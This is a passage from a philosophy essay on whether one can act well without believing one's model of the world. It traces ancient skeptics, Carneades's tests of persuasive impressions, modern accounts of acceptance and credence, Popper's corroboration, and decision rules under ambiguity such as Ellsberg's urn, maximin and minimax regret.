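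In modern terms, the skeptic has a world model, though Sextus had no such concept. Remembered associations let the skeptic predict what will follow from an action, and Zhu's broad definition requires little more than that. A skeptical courier might remember that the bridge usually closes after heavy rain, see dark clouds upstream and take the ring road, while suspending judgment about why rivers flood. The Empiricists' method needs only memories that are right often enough and open to correction, contrary to Lucullus's argument that no craft is possible without memories that could not be false.

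Remembered association is a limited guide, however. Bullock points out that everyone with a scar was once born, yet a scar is a sign of a past wound, not of birth. Sextus never explains why. A skeptic could get some help from comparing people who have scars with people who don't, since both groups were born. A related problem matters more for action. Because Sextus takes no position on causes, fire can be a sign of smoke just as smoke can be a sign of fire. But putting out the fire gets rid of the smoke, while fanning away the smoke does nothing to the fire. The skeptic would have to learn this by trying both or by watching someone else try. That is possible with smoke, but it is a bad way to learn when the action is dangerous and can't be repeated.

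### The wagon and the tyrant

A person who follows appearances steps aside when a wagon appears to be coming, so the story that Pyrrho's friends had to pull him out of the way of wagons does not describe someone living by the four guides, and it does not count against the reply. Diogenes Laertius, who tells the story, also reports that Pyrrho followed appearances. He was writing in the third century CE, some five hundred years after Pyrrho's death (Vogt, Bett and colleagues, 2015, *Pyrrhonian Skepticism in Diogenes Laertius*). Pyrrho also lived to about ninety, which would have been unlikely if he had ignored traffic, even with friends looking after him. And he may not have suspended judgment in the later sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on ancient skepticism, he likely held a positive doctrine that things are in themselves indeterminate.

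In another story, he walks past a drowning man, unmoved. This one is harder to set aside, because later skeptics also hoped to be less troubled than other people. A Stoic could say that a calm passerby is better able to help. Sextus would have to say that the skeptic helps if feeling or custom prompts it.

Sextus had to defend a similar answer against a harder example. A tyrant orders a skeptic to do something unspeakable, and the skeptic must either refuse and die or obey to escape torture. Critics argued that either choice shows a preference, which only someone confident that some things really should be chosen and others avoided can have. Sextus replied that the skeptic will "perhaps" choose one and avoid the other according to the preconception that goes with ancestral laws and customs. He added that the skeptic will bear the situation more easily than a dogmatist would, having no further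 opinion about it.

Grgić supposes that the tyrant orders a woman to kill her parents. It appears to her both that custom requires her to save them and that the tyrant's cruelty makes this impossible. She can't reject either appearance, but she acts on only one. If she spares her parents and someone asks why, she can mention her customs and say no more. A dogmatist would also explain why one should follow those customs or some other standard.

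This shows that a person can choose between terrible options without a theory of what is good by nature, but not which option the skeptic will choose. Feelings, including fear, are also one of the four guides, so Sextus needed to explain why custom should outweigh the fear of torture, but he said only that "perhaps" it would. A believer might give way under torture too, but would at least have a reason to think that giving way was wrong.

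The appeal to custom also makes the skeptic's conduct depend on where the skeptic grew up. Sextus Empiricus collected examples of conflicting customs. He wrote that Persians married their mothers and Egyptians married their sisters, while his own society forbade both. A skeptic will follow the local rule and suspend judgment about whether it is any better than the others. *Du scepticisme en politique* (Marchand, 2014) argues that Sextus was describing how people act, not recommending that they obey their laws and customs. On that reading, Sextus does not preach conformity, but his appeal to custom gives no assurance that the customs are worth following.

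Grgić raises a different worry, that the skeptic's life may not be the ordinary one Sextus said it was. Ordinary people avoid incest because they believe it is wrong. The skeptic avoids it too, while keeping in mind that some Stoics argued it was morally indifferent. They behave the same way, but ordinary people might not recognize the skeptic's way of life as their own.

Custom helps least in situations too new to have any. Suppose the courier comes to a square where cars, bicycles and pedestrians mix without markings or signals. The courier can still watch what others do, remember similar places and think ahead. As Bullock notes, Sextus allowed skeptics any thoughts that arise from how things strike them, provided they do not conclude that things are really so. Most new situations are made up of familiar parts, so this helps a great deal. However, the courier has to see which past case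 the new one resembles, and Sextus gives no method for that. The resemblance may simply strike the courier, as smoke brings fire to mind. In that case, an experienced courier will probably manage well and a beginner badly, whether or not they have beliefs.

The skeptic is at a greater disadvantage when a situation is not similar enough to anything anyone has experienced. An engineer can work out from a theory of materials that a new kind of bridge will collapse under a certain load, although nobody has ever built one. Remembered associations are of very little help in predicting this. A skeptical engineer could still do the calculation if it is possible to reason from a theory without believing it, but that requires more than the four guides provide.

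### Whether the skeptic has beliefs after all

Sextus said that skeptics live without beliefs, but modern scholars disagree about what he meant. Much of the dispute concerns a short passage in the *Outlines*, where he says that skeptics assent to the feelings that appearances force on them. A skeptic who feels hot, for example, would not say, "I seem not to be hot". They do not assent to claims about the non-evident matters that the sciences investigate. The question is whether assenting to these feelings amounts to belief.

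Michael Frede argued in *The Sceptic's Beliefs* (1979) that a skeptic can have beliefs. A skeptic who comes indoors and is asked whether it is still raining would say yes or no like anyone else, and would mean the same by it. On Frede's view, a belief about anything can be dogmatic or undogmatic, depending on how the person came to hold it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a skeptic may believe that it is day because it looks light outside, but someone who reaches the same belief by calculating the position of the sun has gone beyond appearances. In 1984 Frede explained the distinction in terms of two kinds of assent. A skeptic can be left with the thought that something is so without going on to claim that it is true.

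In 1980, Myles Burnyeat denied that the skeptic has any beliefs. He argued that truth in Greek philosophy had always been a matter of how things really are, so a statement about how things appear is neither true nor false. A skeptic who says that the honey appears sweet acknowledges an appearance without believing anything about the honey.

Jonathan Barnes (1982) gave the two positions the names scholars now use. A "rustic" skeptic suspends judgment about everything, while an "urbane" skeptic does so about philosophy and science but keeps everyday beliefs. Barnes argued that a skeptic can treat anything as a non-evident matter, even whether honey is sweet, so suspension can extend to everyday beliefs. He compared the skeptic's reports to saying "ouch", which expresses pain without stating that one is in pain. He also tried to describe the four guides without mentioning beliefs. On his account,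 hunger alone can send the skeptic to food, as it does an animal. Learning medicine is like learning to ride, since the teacher passes on an ability, not beliefs. Custom alone can keep a skeptical driver on the right-hand side of the road, without any belief about what the custom is.

The driving example works well enough on a familiar road, but a French driver who comes off the ferry in England has to change habits. It is hard to describe that change without saying that the driver has realized the custom is different. Remembered signs raise a similar problem. *Skeptic Semiotics* argues that they spare the skeptic from forming elaborate beliefs, because one experience reminds the skeptic of another. But a doctor who sees a wound to the heart, is reminded of death, and sends for the family seems to expect the patient to die. According to Bullock, Barnes himself admitted that what Sextus says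 about signs is misleading if the skeptic has no beliefs.

Frede's interpretation has difficulties too. Sextus had arguments for suspending judgment about whether honey is sweet, since it tastes bitter to people with jaundice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an urbane skeptic suspends judgment as far as the arguments go, but cannot help believing that the honey is sweet. So the same person suspends judgment about a claim and believes it. The article still favors Frede, largely because Sextus was using Stoic language, and to a Stoic, assenting to an impression meant judging it to be true. This argument is less decisive than it looks, because Sextus was evidently willing to depart from Stoic usage. He described the skeptic's assent as forced and as free of opinion, and the Stoics would have called either description a contradiction in terms.

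Gail Fine and Casey Perin defend an intermediate view, that skeptics have beliefs, but only about how things appear to them. Gisela Striker has suggested that the disagreement is partly about words, since anyone who acts in the right way has beliefs in a weak sense of the word.

If Frede is right, Sextus does not provide an example of someone acting well without believing their world model. The courier believes that the bridge is open and that it usually closes after rain, and suspends judgment only about the theories that would explain why. The inaction objection then does not apply to the skeptic, who has enough beliefs to act on.

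Burnyeat's and Barnes's readings make the skeptic far more interesting for this question, but also harder to believe in. Appearances would have to do everything that beliefs normally do in planning and prediction. If the skeptics really lived this way, then competence does not require belief. Burnyeat doubted that they could fully manage it. He argued that a skeptic who has become tranquil must in some sense be satisfied that no answers are forthcoming and that the opposing claims are equal, which looks like a belief. But his doubt concerns the skeptic's peace of mind, which a courier might not need to deliver parcels well.

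On Fine and Perin's view, the courier believes the bridge looks open, which is a belief about the courier and not about the city. The courier would then be acting on a world model without believing it. The courier would still need something like the impulse Arcesilaus described to get from that belief to crossing.

Grgić thinks that the skeptic should refuse to say whether they have beliefs. Belief is a theoretical notion that philosophers disagree about, so the skeptic can suspend judgment about whether their own assent counts as belief. Hunger is enough to explain why a skeptic eats. This approach fits how Sextus treats other questions, and it challenges his critics' assumption that every action needs an explanation in terms of belief. It is less useful to an outsider who wants to know whether the courier believes the map, because even if the courier declines to answer, the outsider still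 has to decide what would count as believing it.

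## The reply that one can act on what is plausible without holding it true

Carneades, who became head of the Academy roughly a century after Arcesilaus did, added a method for comparing impressions, which Arcesilaus's account had lacked. He proposed that people go by persuasive impressions instead of the Stoics' cognitive ones. Cicero translated *pithanon*, the Greek word for "persuasive", as *probabile*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* (2004) explains as that which invites approval. A persuasive impression may turn out to be false, so following it does not require certainty. Carneades's pupils disagreed about whether it requires belief. Modern philosophers are similarly divided over whether one can act on a theory without believing it, but the two disputes are only analogous, because the modern arguments come from debates about science, action and probability.

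### Carneades's three tests

An impression may or may not match its object, and it may or may not convince the person who has it. People can't step outside their impressions to check the match, so Carneades started from what convinces them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Greek Skepticism* explains. According to Obdrzalek, he set aside dim impressions, such as those of small or distant objects, and kept those that are vivid and appear true. Some of these are false, but Carneades thought that most are true and that the exceptions are no reason to distrust the rest.

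The Stoics objected that nobody can get by in life if they are swayed by every stray impression. Carneades answered with further tests, which Allen (1994), in *Academic Probabilism and Stoic Epistemology*, reconstructs from Sextus's *Against the Logicians*. The person first checks whether the impression conflicts with anything else they perceive or remember. Impressions are connected like links in a chain, and a doctor diagnoses a fever from the patient's pulse and flushed skin as well as from temperature. The bridge may look open to the courier from a distance, but a barrier across the road would count against that impression. If the person finds no such conflict, the impression is uncontradicted as well as persuasive.

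The most demanding test concerns the conditions in which the person formed the impression. Sextus lists many things to check, including whether the observer is mad or has dull eyes, and whether the object is too small, the air too murky or the distance too great. He compares this to the way citizens examine candidates for public office. Allen's example is a person who glimpses a friend boarding a train a long way down the platform. There may be nothing that conflicts with the impression that it was the friend, but a brief glance at that distance is weak evidence.

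How far to take the testing depends on the stakes and the time available. Blackson's *Academic Justifications of Assent* quotes a passage in which Sextus compares the method to questioning witnesses. In a small matter people question one witness, in a greater matter several, and in the most important matters they cross-question each witness on what the others have said. A courier delivering a birthday card can cross the bridge because it looks open, while one driving a truckload of glass should get out and inspect the planks. But dangerous situations, which call for more testing, often leave the least time for it.

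In his shorter account, Sextus Empiricus puts thorough examination before the check for conflicts. Allen argues that this order must be wrong, because an impression that someone has compared with related ones is, to that extent, already uncontradicted.

No amount of testing rules out error, and testing can even cause it. One of Sextus's examples is Menelaus, who meets his wife Helen in Egypt after the Trojan War. She has been there all along, and the woman he brought back from Troy is a phantom. He sees the real Helen in perfect conditions but doesn't believe it is her, because he is sure that Helen has been traveling with him. This is an odd illustration of a method for finding the truth, and Allen suggests that Carneades also meant it as an argument against the Stoics. If Menelaus can reasonably reject an impression this clear, then clarity does not guarantee truth in the way they supposed.

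The example also shows a limit of the method. Each test compares an impression with the rest of the person's world model, so if most of the model is wrong, a correct impression may fail. A courier with a ten-year-old map might at first take an accurate detour sign for a prank. Carneades can say that the courier will meet more and more conflicts and eventually doubt the map, but the tests give no way to tell when.

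### The rope and the voyage

In the best-known example, which Obdrzalek summarizes, a man walks into an unlit room and sees what looks like a snake. It is a coil of rope, but he has no time to find out, so he jumps over it. He turns back and notices that it has not moved, which suggests that it is not a snake. But he knows that snakes also lie still when numb with cold, so he prods it with a stick. It stays still, and he accepts that it is not a snake.

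The man acts sensibly even when his impression is false. Jumping took little effort and would have saved him from a bite if the coil had been a snake. When he has time to investigate, he uses what he knows about snakes to devise a test that a live one would probably fail. Prodding the coil goes beyond checking the light or his eyesight because it gives him a new impression. The test also shows how much of a world model the method needs, since the man relies on a connection between cold and stillness. A critic could ask whether he believes in that connection.

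The man with the rope is judging something in front of him, but people also have to act on predictions. Cicero gives the example of a wise man boarding a ship, who cannot have grasped that the voyage will go as he intends. If he is sailing only four miles in calm weather, with a reliable crew and a good helmsman, a safe arrival will seem probable, and he will plan on that basis. Remembered signs of the kind Sextus allowed could also lead him to expect a safe arrival. Carneades's method helps him compare this voyage with a longer one in worse weather and decide which to take.

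Lucullus objected that a man who admits he might be wrong will hesitate to act. Cicero replies that the same thought should also stop the Stoics from sailing, sowing crops, marrying or having children, since they too follow nothing but probability in these matters. This is a good answer to the claim that action requires guaranteed truth, but a weaker one to the claim that it requires assent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on ancient skepticism mentions a possible Stoic response, that a wise person who lacks a cognitive impression can sometimes assent to what is reasonable. A Stoic sailor could therefore assent to the claim that it is reasonable to expect a safe crossing.

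Cicero thinks such assent is unnecessary. The wise man is "not a statue carved out of stone or hewn out of timber", and he has a mind and senses that things can move. Carneades pointed out that mad people act on their impressions as easily as anyone else. This suggests that people don't need a guarantee of truth to act, but it doesn't show that they act without assent, because a Stoic would say that mad people also assent, though badly.

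Cicero also answers Lucullus's argument that crafts depend on memories that could not be false. He gives the example of Polyaenus, a great mathematician who became a follower of Epicurus and came to believe that all geometry is false. Cicero says Polyaenus surely did not forget the geometry he had learned. If Cicero is right, a person can remember a whole theory without believing it, and could presumably still work through its proofs. The engineer predicting how a new kind of bridge will behave needs this ability, which Sextus's four guides did not clearly provide.

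### How Carneades's pupils divided

Carneades wrote nothing, and his pupil Clitomachus, who later led the Academy, said he had never been able to find out what Carneades accepted. When Philo of Larissa arrived in Athens in the 130s BCE, the school was sharply divided over Carneades' legacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philo of Larissa* describes a radical party under Clitomachus and a more moderate one under Metrodorus of Stratonicea. Philo became the best-known defender of the moderate view.

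Allen explains that Clitomachus and Philo each had to give up one of the Stoics' premises to avoid the conclusion that a wise person without cognitive impressions could not act. Clitomachus denied that action requires assent, while Philo allowed the wise person to assent to impressions that might be false.

Cicero reports that Clitomachus distinguished two meanings of "withholding assent": never accepting anything outright as true, and refusing to answer yes or no to any question. The wise man withholds assent only in the first sense, so he still answers questions and acts. When someone asks him whether the ship will arrive, he says yes, because it appears so and nothing counts against it. Clitomachus insisted that this approval is not assent.

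What the wise man means by "yes" is unclear. Blackson discusses Charles Brittain's interpretation, on which the wise man acts on a persuasive impression as if it were true, without taking it to be true or treating its persuasiveness as evidence of truth. Blackson finds this implausible. If a witness's testimony makes an impression persuasive, the testimony is a reason to think the impression is true, and someone who follows the impression because of the testimony seems to accept that it is such a reason. Blackson concludes that Philo's and Clitomachus's parties both had beliefs and disagreed only about what justifies them. Philo's party said that their method produces beliefs that resemble the truth, while Clitomachus's party saw no need to point to any such fact.

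Blackson's reading makes Clitomachus more sensible, but it fits awkwardly with Clitomachus's own words. He said the wise man answers without assent, and he praised Carneades for an "almost Herculean labour" in driving assent out of people's minds like a wild beast. Blackson takes the beast to be hasty thinking, not belief as such. The tests are a bigger problem for Brittain, because it is hard to see why anyone would check the light and the distance without caring whether the impression was true. Allen considers the possibility that people simply stop trusting an impression when they notice a conflict, without taking the conflict as a reason. He thinks the Academics probably allowed for reasons too, and held that people start by reacting naturally and get better at it through reflection.

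Sextus thought that even Clitomachus went too far. In the *Outlines*, he distinguishes two ways of believing. A boy believes his tutor by following along without any strong inclination, while a man with no self-control believes someone who recommends an extravagant life because he eagerly wants to. Sextus says his own school believes as the boy does, while Carneades and Clitomachus followed persuasive impressions with a strong inclination. He also says that someone who prefers one thing to another as more probable is no longer a skeptic. His account is partisan, but he identifies what the Academics had added, since comparing impressions is a way of taking sides between them.

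For Philo's party, the wise man may hold opinions as long as he understands that they are only opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with a scene in Plato's *Republic* where Socrates calls belief without knowledge shameful, and the others reply that stating one's beliefs as beliefs is different from stating them as if one knew. After moving to Rome, Philo went further and argued that people can know things, though not by the Stoics' standard. This is not surprising, since a courier who believes the bridge is open but admits they may be wrong is much like any other sensible person.

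Philo therefore concedes that action needs belief and denies only that it needs certainty. Obdrzalek defends a middle position, on which a person who follows a persuasive impression takes it to be probably true but still withholds the kind of assent the Stoics meant. She warns that this may commit Carneades to the unskeptical claim that people sometimes have infallible access to the truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related difficulty, that it is unclear how anyone could identify what resembles the truth without being able to identify the truth. Clitomachus avoids this problem if he makes no claim about resemblance, but then he must explain why tested impressions are better guides than untested ones.

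### Accepting a theory without believing it

The best-known modern counterpart to Clitomachus's approval comes from Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, a view in the philosophy of science. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he argues that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that all their claims about observable things are true. A physicist who accepts a theory of electrons believes what it implies about instrument readings and cloud chamber tracks, and she commits herself to using it in her research and explanations. But she can suspend judgment about whether electrons exist.

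Van Fraassen supports this with an example from Newton, who held that the solar system's center of gravity is at rest in absolute space. If it instead moved through absolute space at a constant speed, Newton's laws would predict the same motions of the planets relative to one another, so no observation could show which version is true. A person can use Newton's theory to predict an eclipse without having a view on which version is true.

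Constructive empiricism would let an engineer calculate the load on a new bridge from a theory about atoms while suspending judgment about atoms. It helps the courier much less. Streets and bridges are observable, so anyone who accepts a map in van Fraassen's sense believes everything on it. Empirical adequacy also covers all observable events, including future ones and ones nobody will ever see. Sextus would hardly have affirmed that much about any theory.

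In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), L. Jonathan Cohen distinguishes belief, a disposition to feel that something is true when one considers it, from acceptance, a policy of using a claim as a premise in deciding what to do or think. People can choose their premises but not what they feel to be true. A lawyer may accept for professional purposes that a client is innocent without feeling that it is true. Accepting premises also commits a person to whatever they can see follows from them, whereas someone can believe an argument's premises without feeling that its conclusion is true. A courier could accept the map in this sense and plan a whole day's route from it.

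But if belief is a feeling that something is true, Clitomachus's wise man may have beliefs. Cicero says that many things seem true to him, and he can't help that. But the Stoics' assent was up to the agent, as acceptance is for Cohen. Ordinary belief usually combines a feeling that a claim is true with a readiness to rely on it, so whether the skeptic has beliefs depends partly on which of these one considers essential.

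Michael Bratman separates belief from acceptance because people take different things for granted in different situations. In *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992), he imagines owning a chair and a tall ladder and being equally confident that each is in good condition. He takes the chair's condition for granted when he is about to sit down, but not the ladder's when he is about to climb, because a mistake about the ladder would be much worse. Similarly, someone budgeting for building work may assume that every cost will come in at the top of its estimated range, although they would bet on a different total. Carneades also varied his standard with the stakes, but he did so by asking for more tests of an impression before a person relies on it. Bratman's example shows that a person may reasonably rely on one thing and not another even when equally confident of both.

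Paul Horwich objected in 1991 that acceptance may be belief under another name. Suppose a physicist uses a theory for every purpose, including predicting, explaining, designing experiments and building instruments. If belief is the mental state that leads people to do these things, she believes the theory, whatever she says about it. The objection doesn't apply to Bratman's examples, because there is always some purpose, such as a bet, for which the person would not use the premise. A world model is a harder case, since an agent may rely on it in everything it does.

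Van Fraassen answers that a scientist can think and talk entirely in a theory's terms without committing herself to its truth. People also have reasons to accept a theory that are not reasons to believe it. For example, a simple theory is easier to use, but this does not make it more likely to be true. He adds that someone who believes in electrons, and not merely in what the theory says about observable things, runs no greater risk of being refuted by experience, so he regards the extra belief as a mere show of courage.

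This reply shows that the accepter and the believer hold different opinions, but not that they behave differently. Their behavior may differ when they combine theories. If two theories are true, everything they jointly imply is true, but two theories that are each right about observable things can still give a false prediction when combined. A physicist who believes both theories should therefore expect their joint predictions to come true, while one who merely accepts them has reason to test those predictions first. Van Fraassen discusses this case and thinks that scientists are in fact cautious when they combine theories. If he is right, acceptance can differ from belief in practice, although an agent with a single theory that it never combines with anything else would not show the difference.

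### Credence in place of belief

Richard Jeffrey is closer to Philo, because he lets the agent have opinions about what is true. But he thought these opinions should be credences, and that an agent with credences doesn't need outright belief. He first argued for this in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), a reply to Richard Rudner. Rudner had argued that scientists must make value judgments, because the amount of evidence they need to accept a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey answered that the same hypothesis bears on many decisions with different stakes. Whether a batch of polio vaccine contains live virus matters more if doctors will give it to children than if vets will give it to animals. No single standard of acceptance suits both cases, so scientists should report how probable the hypothesis is and let others weigh the consequences.

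Suppose the man has a credence of 0.95 that the coil is a rope and 0.05 that it is a snake. He values a rope at 10, a bite at −1,000, and leaving the coil alone at 0. The expected value of grabbing it is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, so he should not grab it, even though he is nearly certain that it is a rope. Suppose also that prodding the coil would always reveal whether it is a snake, and that he values the time and effort this takes at −1. If he prods it first and picks it up only if it is a rope, the expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5, so this is his best option.

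If the local snakes are harmless and a bite counts for only −10, the expected value of grabbing the coil straight away is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, and prodding it first is no longer worth the trouble. So the man tests more when the stakes are higher, as Carneades recommended. His credence that the coil is a rope is 0.95 in both cases, and he can do the calculation without concluding that it is one. If del Rio is right that a credence does not settle whether someone has suspended judgment, the man could do all this while still undecided.

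Carneades did not use numbers, and *probabile* does not mean mathematical probability. In *Applying Recent Argumentation Methods to Some Ancient Examples of Plausible Reasoning*, Walton, Tindale and Gordon (2014) argue that plausibility concerns how things normally go in familiar situations, and they analyze such reasoning with an AI model of argument named after Carneades. They borrow an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an object looks red to someone who then learns that a red light is shining on it. Learning this removes the person's reason to think the object is red but gives no reason to think it isn't, since red things also look red in red light. Taking the light into account resembles Carneades's check on the conditions of perception. Jeffrey could say that the person's credence should return to what it was before they looked, but that doesn't much help someone who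 had no idea what color to expect.

Skeptics could also object that a credence is itself a judgment. Jeffrey would have agreed, and he called a later collection of his essays *Probability and the Art of Judgment* (1992). A credence of 0.95 that the coil is a rope is a degree of confidence that shows up in what the man would risk. It is not a belief that the coil is a rope, and it need not be a belief about a probability. This is a fair defense against the Stoics, because the man has not accepted any impression as true. It would not satisfy Sextus, who refused to rank impressions as more or less probable, because Jeffrey's agent still favors one impression over another even without believing it.

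A more practical difficulty is that the courier in the earlier example, who divides all their credence between two editions of the map, rules out the possibility that both are wrong. One remedy is to reserve some credence for that possibility. Suppose the courier gives 0.63 to the edition with the bridge, 0.27 to the edition without it, and 0.1 to both being wrong. With the earlier travel times of 10 and 40 minutes, the expected time over the bridge is 0.63 × 10 + 0.27 × 40 + 0.1 × *t*, or 17.1 + 0.1*t* minutes, where *t* is how many minutes the trip takes if both editions are wrong. If the ring road always takes 20 minutes, the courier should take the bridge only if *t* is less than 29.

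But "neither map is right" is not a map, and it gives no information about *t*. The courier has to guess, perhaps from how badly other old maps have failed. The guess may be good, but it adds another assumption to a model the courier set out not to trust. An agent that never considers the true model may also learn the wrong things from its evidence, even if it revises its credences by Jeffrey's own rule.

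### Acting on the best-tested theory

Karl Popper rejected belief as a basis for science and denied that evidence can make a theory more probable. In his view, tests can refute a general theory but can never support it in a way that tells us about the future. He called a theory that survives severe tests "corroborated", which describes only how it has done so far. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), he argued that people should not rely on any theory when they act, since nobody has shown any to be true, but should prefer the best-tested one as a basis for action because they have to choose. Like Clitomachus, he used tests to decide what to act on without asking anyone to believe it.

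Wesley Salmon, in *Rational Prediction* (1981), asked why a theory's past tests should matter to someone choosing an action, since the action's results all lie in the future. If corroboration is no evidence of how a theory will perform, it gives no reason to prefer the theory's predictions to a fortune-teller's. If it is evidence, then Popper is inferring future success from past success, which is the inductive reasoning he claimed to do without. Clitomachus would face the same question if he really held that persuasiveness is no evidence of truth. Philo could answer that tested impressions are more likely to be true, but he would then have to defend that claim against other skeptics.

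John Watkins, a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, replied that people cannot avoid choosing. He argued that if nothing is known about the future success of any of the competing theories, only their test records can distinguish them, so it is reasonable to choose on that basis. But a difference between theories helps with a choice only if it is relevant. Theories also differ in the length of their names, and nobody thinks that should decide the choice. Watkins shows that choosing the best-tested theory need not conflict with anything the agent knows, but he does not show that it is better than choosing at random.

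Popper's reply also fails when two theories have the same test record. The courier's theory might be that the bridge always holds a loaded bicycle. A rival theory is that the bridge holds one until noon tomorrow and collapses under it after that. Every crossing so far fits both theories, so past tests cannot separate them. Popper would rightly object that the rival theory adds an arbitrary, untested exception, but the courier's prediction for tomorrow afternoon is also untested.

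David Miller, in *Critical Rationalism* (1994), rejected Salmon's demand for a reason. He held that nobody ever has good reasons for expecting a theory to succeed, and that a rational person does not need them as long as she exposes her proposals to criticism and drops the ones that fail. Science helps by ruling out actions that will not work if the theories that have survived criticism so far are true. An engineer, for example, uses the theory of materials to reject designs that will collapse if the theory is true, and builds one she can't find fault with, without first proving that the theory is reliable.

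Miller's position is more consistent than Watkins's because he does not try to support predictions with past tests. But the engineer who criticizes a design assumes that the theory will still hold once the bridge is standing. A rival theory whose predictions differ from tomorrow onward would rule out different designs, and Miller can give no reason to expect the familiar theory to be right. He can say only that people should conjecture that it is and stay alert for mistakes, which most people would find hard to accept if their safety depended on the bridge.

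Salmon asks whether an agent is entitled to its predictions, not whether they come true. If well-tested theories keep working, an engineer who acts on them will build bridges that stand, whether or not she believes the theories or can justify using them. She would then be competent, because her success would depend on a stable feature of the world rather than on luck. But Popper and Miller can't give her a reason, before the bridge opens, to expect it to stand.

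## The reply that one can choose what holds up under many models

Popper, Watkins and Miller all wanted an agent to pick a theory and act on it. An agent who trusts no single theory can instead look for an action that would have acceptable results under every theory it takes seriously. For example, a courier with two maps can take a road that appears on both. Choices are seldom that easy, because the best route on one map may be poor on the other. The courier then needs a way to compare routes without deciding which map is right.

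Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends this approach for public policy. When the evidence fits several theories, scientists often keep the simplest, but Manski knows of no serious reason to think simpler theories are more likely to be true. He wants researchers to work out what follows from the data under assumptions they can defend. This usually gives a range of predictions, and a government can then choose a policy without accepting any one theory.

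### Ellsberg's urn

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave an argument that seems to make such methods unnecessary. He proved that anyone whose choices obey a few plausible axioms acts as though they had a definite credence in every event and maximized expected value. If all reasonable people obey the axioms, Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to what they do.

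Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), described choices that do not fit this picture. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You can win $100 by betting on the color of one ball drawn at random. You first choose between a bet on red and a bet on black. Then you choose between a bet that wins on red or yellow and a bet that wins on black or yellow.

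People often prefer red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. Both bets have a known chance of winning, 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow". The alternatives have unknown chances, which could be anything from 0 to 2/3 for black and from 1/3 to 1 for "red or yellow".

No single set of probabilities fits this pattern. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be a person's credences in red, black and yellow. If they prefer betting on red to betting on black, then *r* > *b*. If they prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", then *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*. Valuing money in an unusual way can't explain the pattern either, since every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

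The pattern violates an axiom that Savage called the sure-thing principle. If two actions have the same result in some case, that case should not affect the choice between them. In Ellsberg's example, yellow pays nothing on either bet in the first choice and $100 on either bet in the second, so yellow should not affect either choice. The principle sounds right, and the economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to it, but many thoughtful people, including Savage himself, wanted to stand by their choices even after Ellsberg explained the conflict. Ellsberg collected these answers informally, and clever people can persist in a choice that isn't rational, but their persistence suggests that a reasonable person might not have a definite credence in everything.

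Ellsberg thought people were responding to how much they knew about the probabilities. He called information ambiguous when it is scanty, unreliable or conflicting. Someone can judge drawing a black ball and drawing a yellow ball equally likely and still ask how far to rely on that judgment.

### Choosing without any probabilities

Suppose the courier reaches a frozen river. Crossing the ice is worth 100 if it holds and −100 if it breaks. Going around by the bridge is worth 40 either way. The courier can also test the ice first, which lowers the final payoff by 10, and we assume the test is always right. If the ice is sound, the courier crosses and ends up with 90. If it isn't, the courier goes to the bridge and ends up with 30.

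| Action | Ice holds | Ice breaks | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the ice | 100 | −100 | −100 | 140 |
| Take the bridge | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Test first | 90 | 30 | 30 | 10 |

If the courier has a credence *p* that the ice will hold, the expected values are 200*p* − 100 for crossing, 40 for the bridge and 30 + 60*p* for testing. The bridge is best when *p* is below 1/6, testing is best between 1/6 and 13/14 (about 0.93), and crossing is best above that. But the courier may have no idea what *p* is.

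The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule, now called maximin, for people in this position. The agent chooses the action whose worst payoff, minₛ *u*(*a*, *s*), is highest, where *u*(*a*, *s*) is the payoff of action *a* in state *s*. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) explains Wald's reasoning that someone without a prior (the credences an agent holds before seeing the evidence) can reasonably look for results that are satisfactory whatever the true state is. Under maximin the courier takes the bridge, because its worst payoff is 40 and the worst payoff of testing is 30.

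This is very cautious, since the courier gives up a possible gain of 50 to avoid a possible loss of 10. Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" and saw that people who follow it may learn nothing from evidence. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) confirms this for doctors choosing a treatment after a randomized trial. Under maximin, they ignore the trial data, whatever the data are. Similarly, even if the courier watches a hundred people cross safely, the ice could still break, so the worst payoff of crossing is still −100.

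In 1951 Savage suggested minimizing regret instead. The regret of action *a* in state *s* is max *u*(*a*′, *s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*), where the maximum is over all available actions *a*′. It is the gap between what the best action would have achieved in that state and what the agent gets. The agent chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest. If the ice holds, a courier who took the bridge has missed out on 60. If it breaks, a courier who tried to cross it is 140 worse off than if they had taken the bridge. A courier who tests the ice first is never more than 10 short of the best result, so testing has the smallest largest regret. The largest regret measures how much the courier could lose by not knowing the state of the ice.

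Critics object that an option the agent turns down can change what the agent chooses. Suppose someone offers the courier a fourth option, a wager that pays 200 if the ice is weak and loses 100 if it is sound. The best payoff when the ice is weak is now 200, so the largest regret rises to 170 for testing and 160 for the bridge, while it is 200 for the wager and 300 for crossing. The courier therefore declines the wager but switches from testing to the bridge. *Econometrics For Decision Making* reports Manski's reply that avoiding such switches has no value in itself. It matters more that an agent who follows the rule need never choose an action that another action beats or equals in every state. This reassures us about the quality of the choice, though the switch still looks odd.

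Neither Wald's rule nor Savage's explains the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn. The worst payoff is $0 for all four bets, and the largest regret is $100 for both bets in each pair. Both rules suit people who know nothing about the probabilities, but the people in Ellsberg's example know that exactly a third of the balls are red.

### Choosing with a set of probabilities

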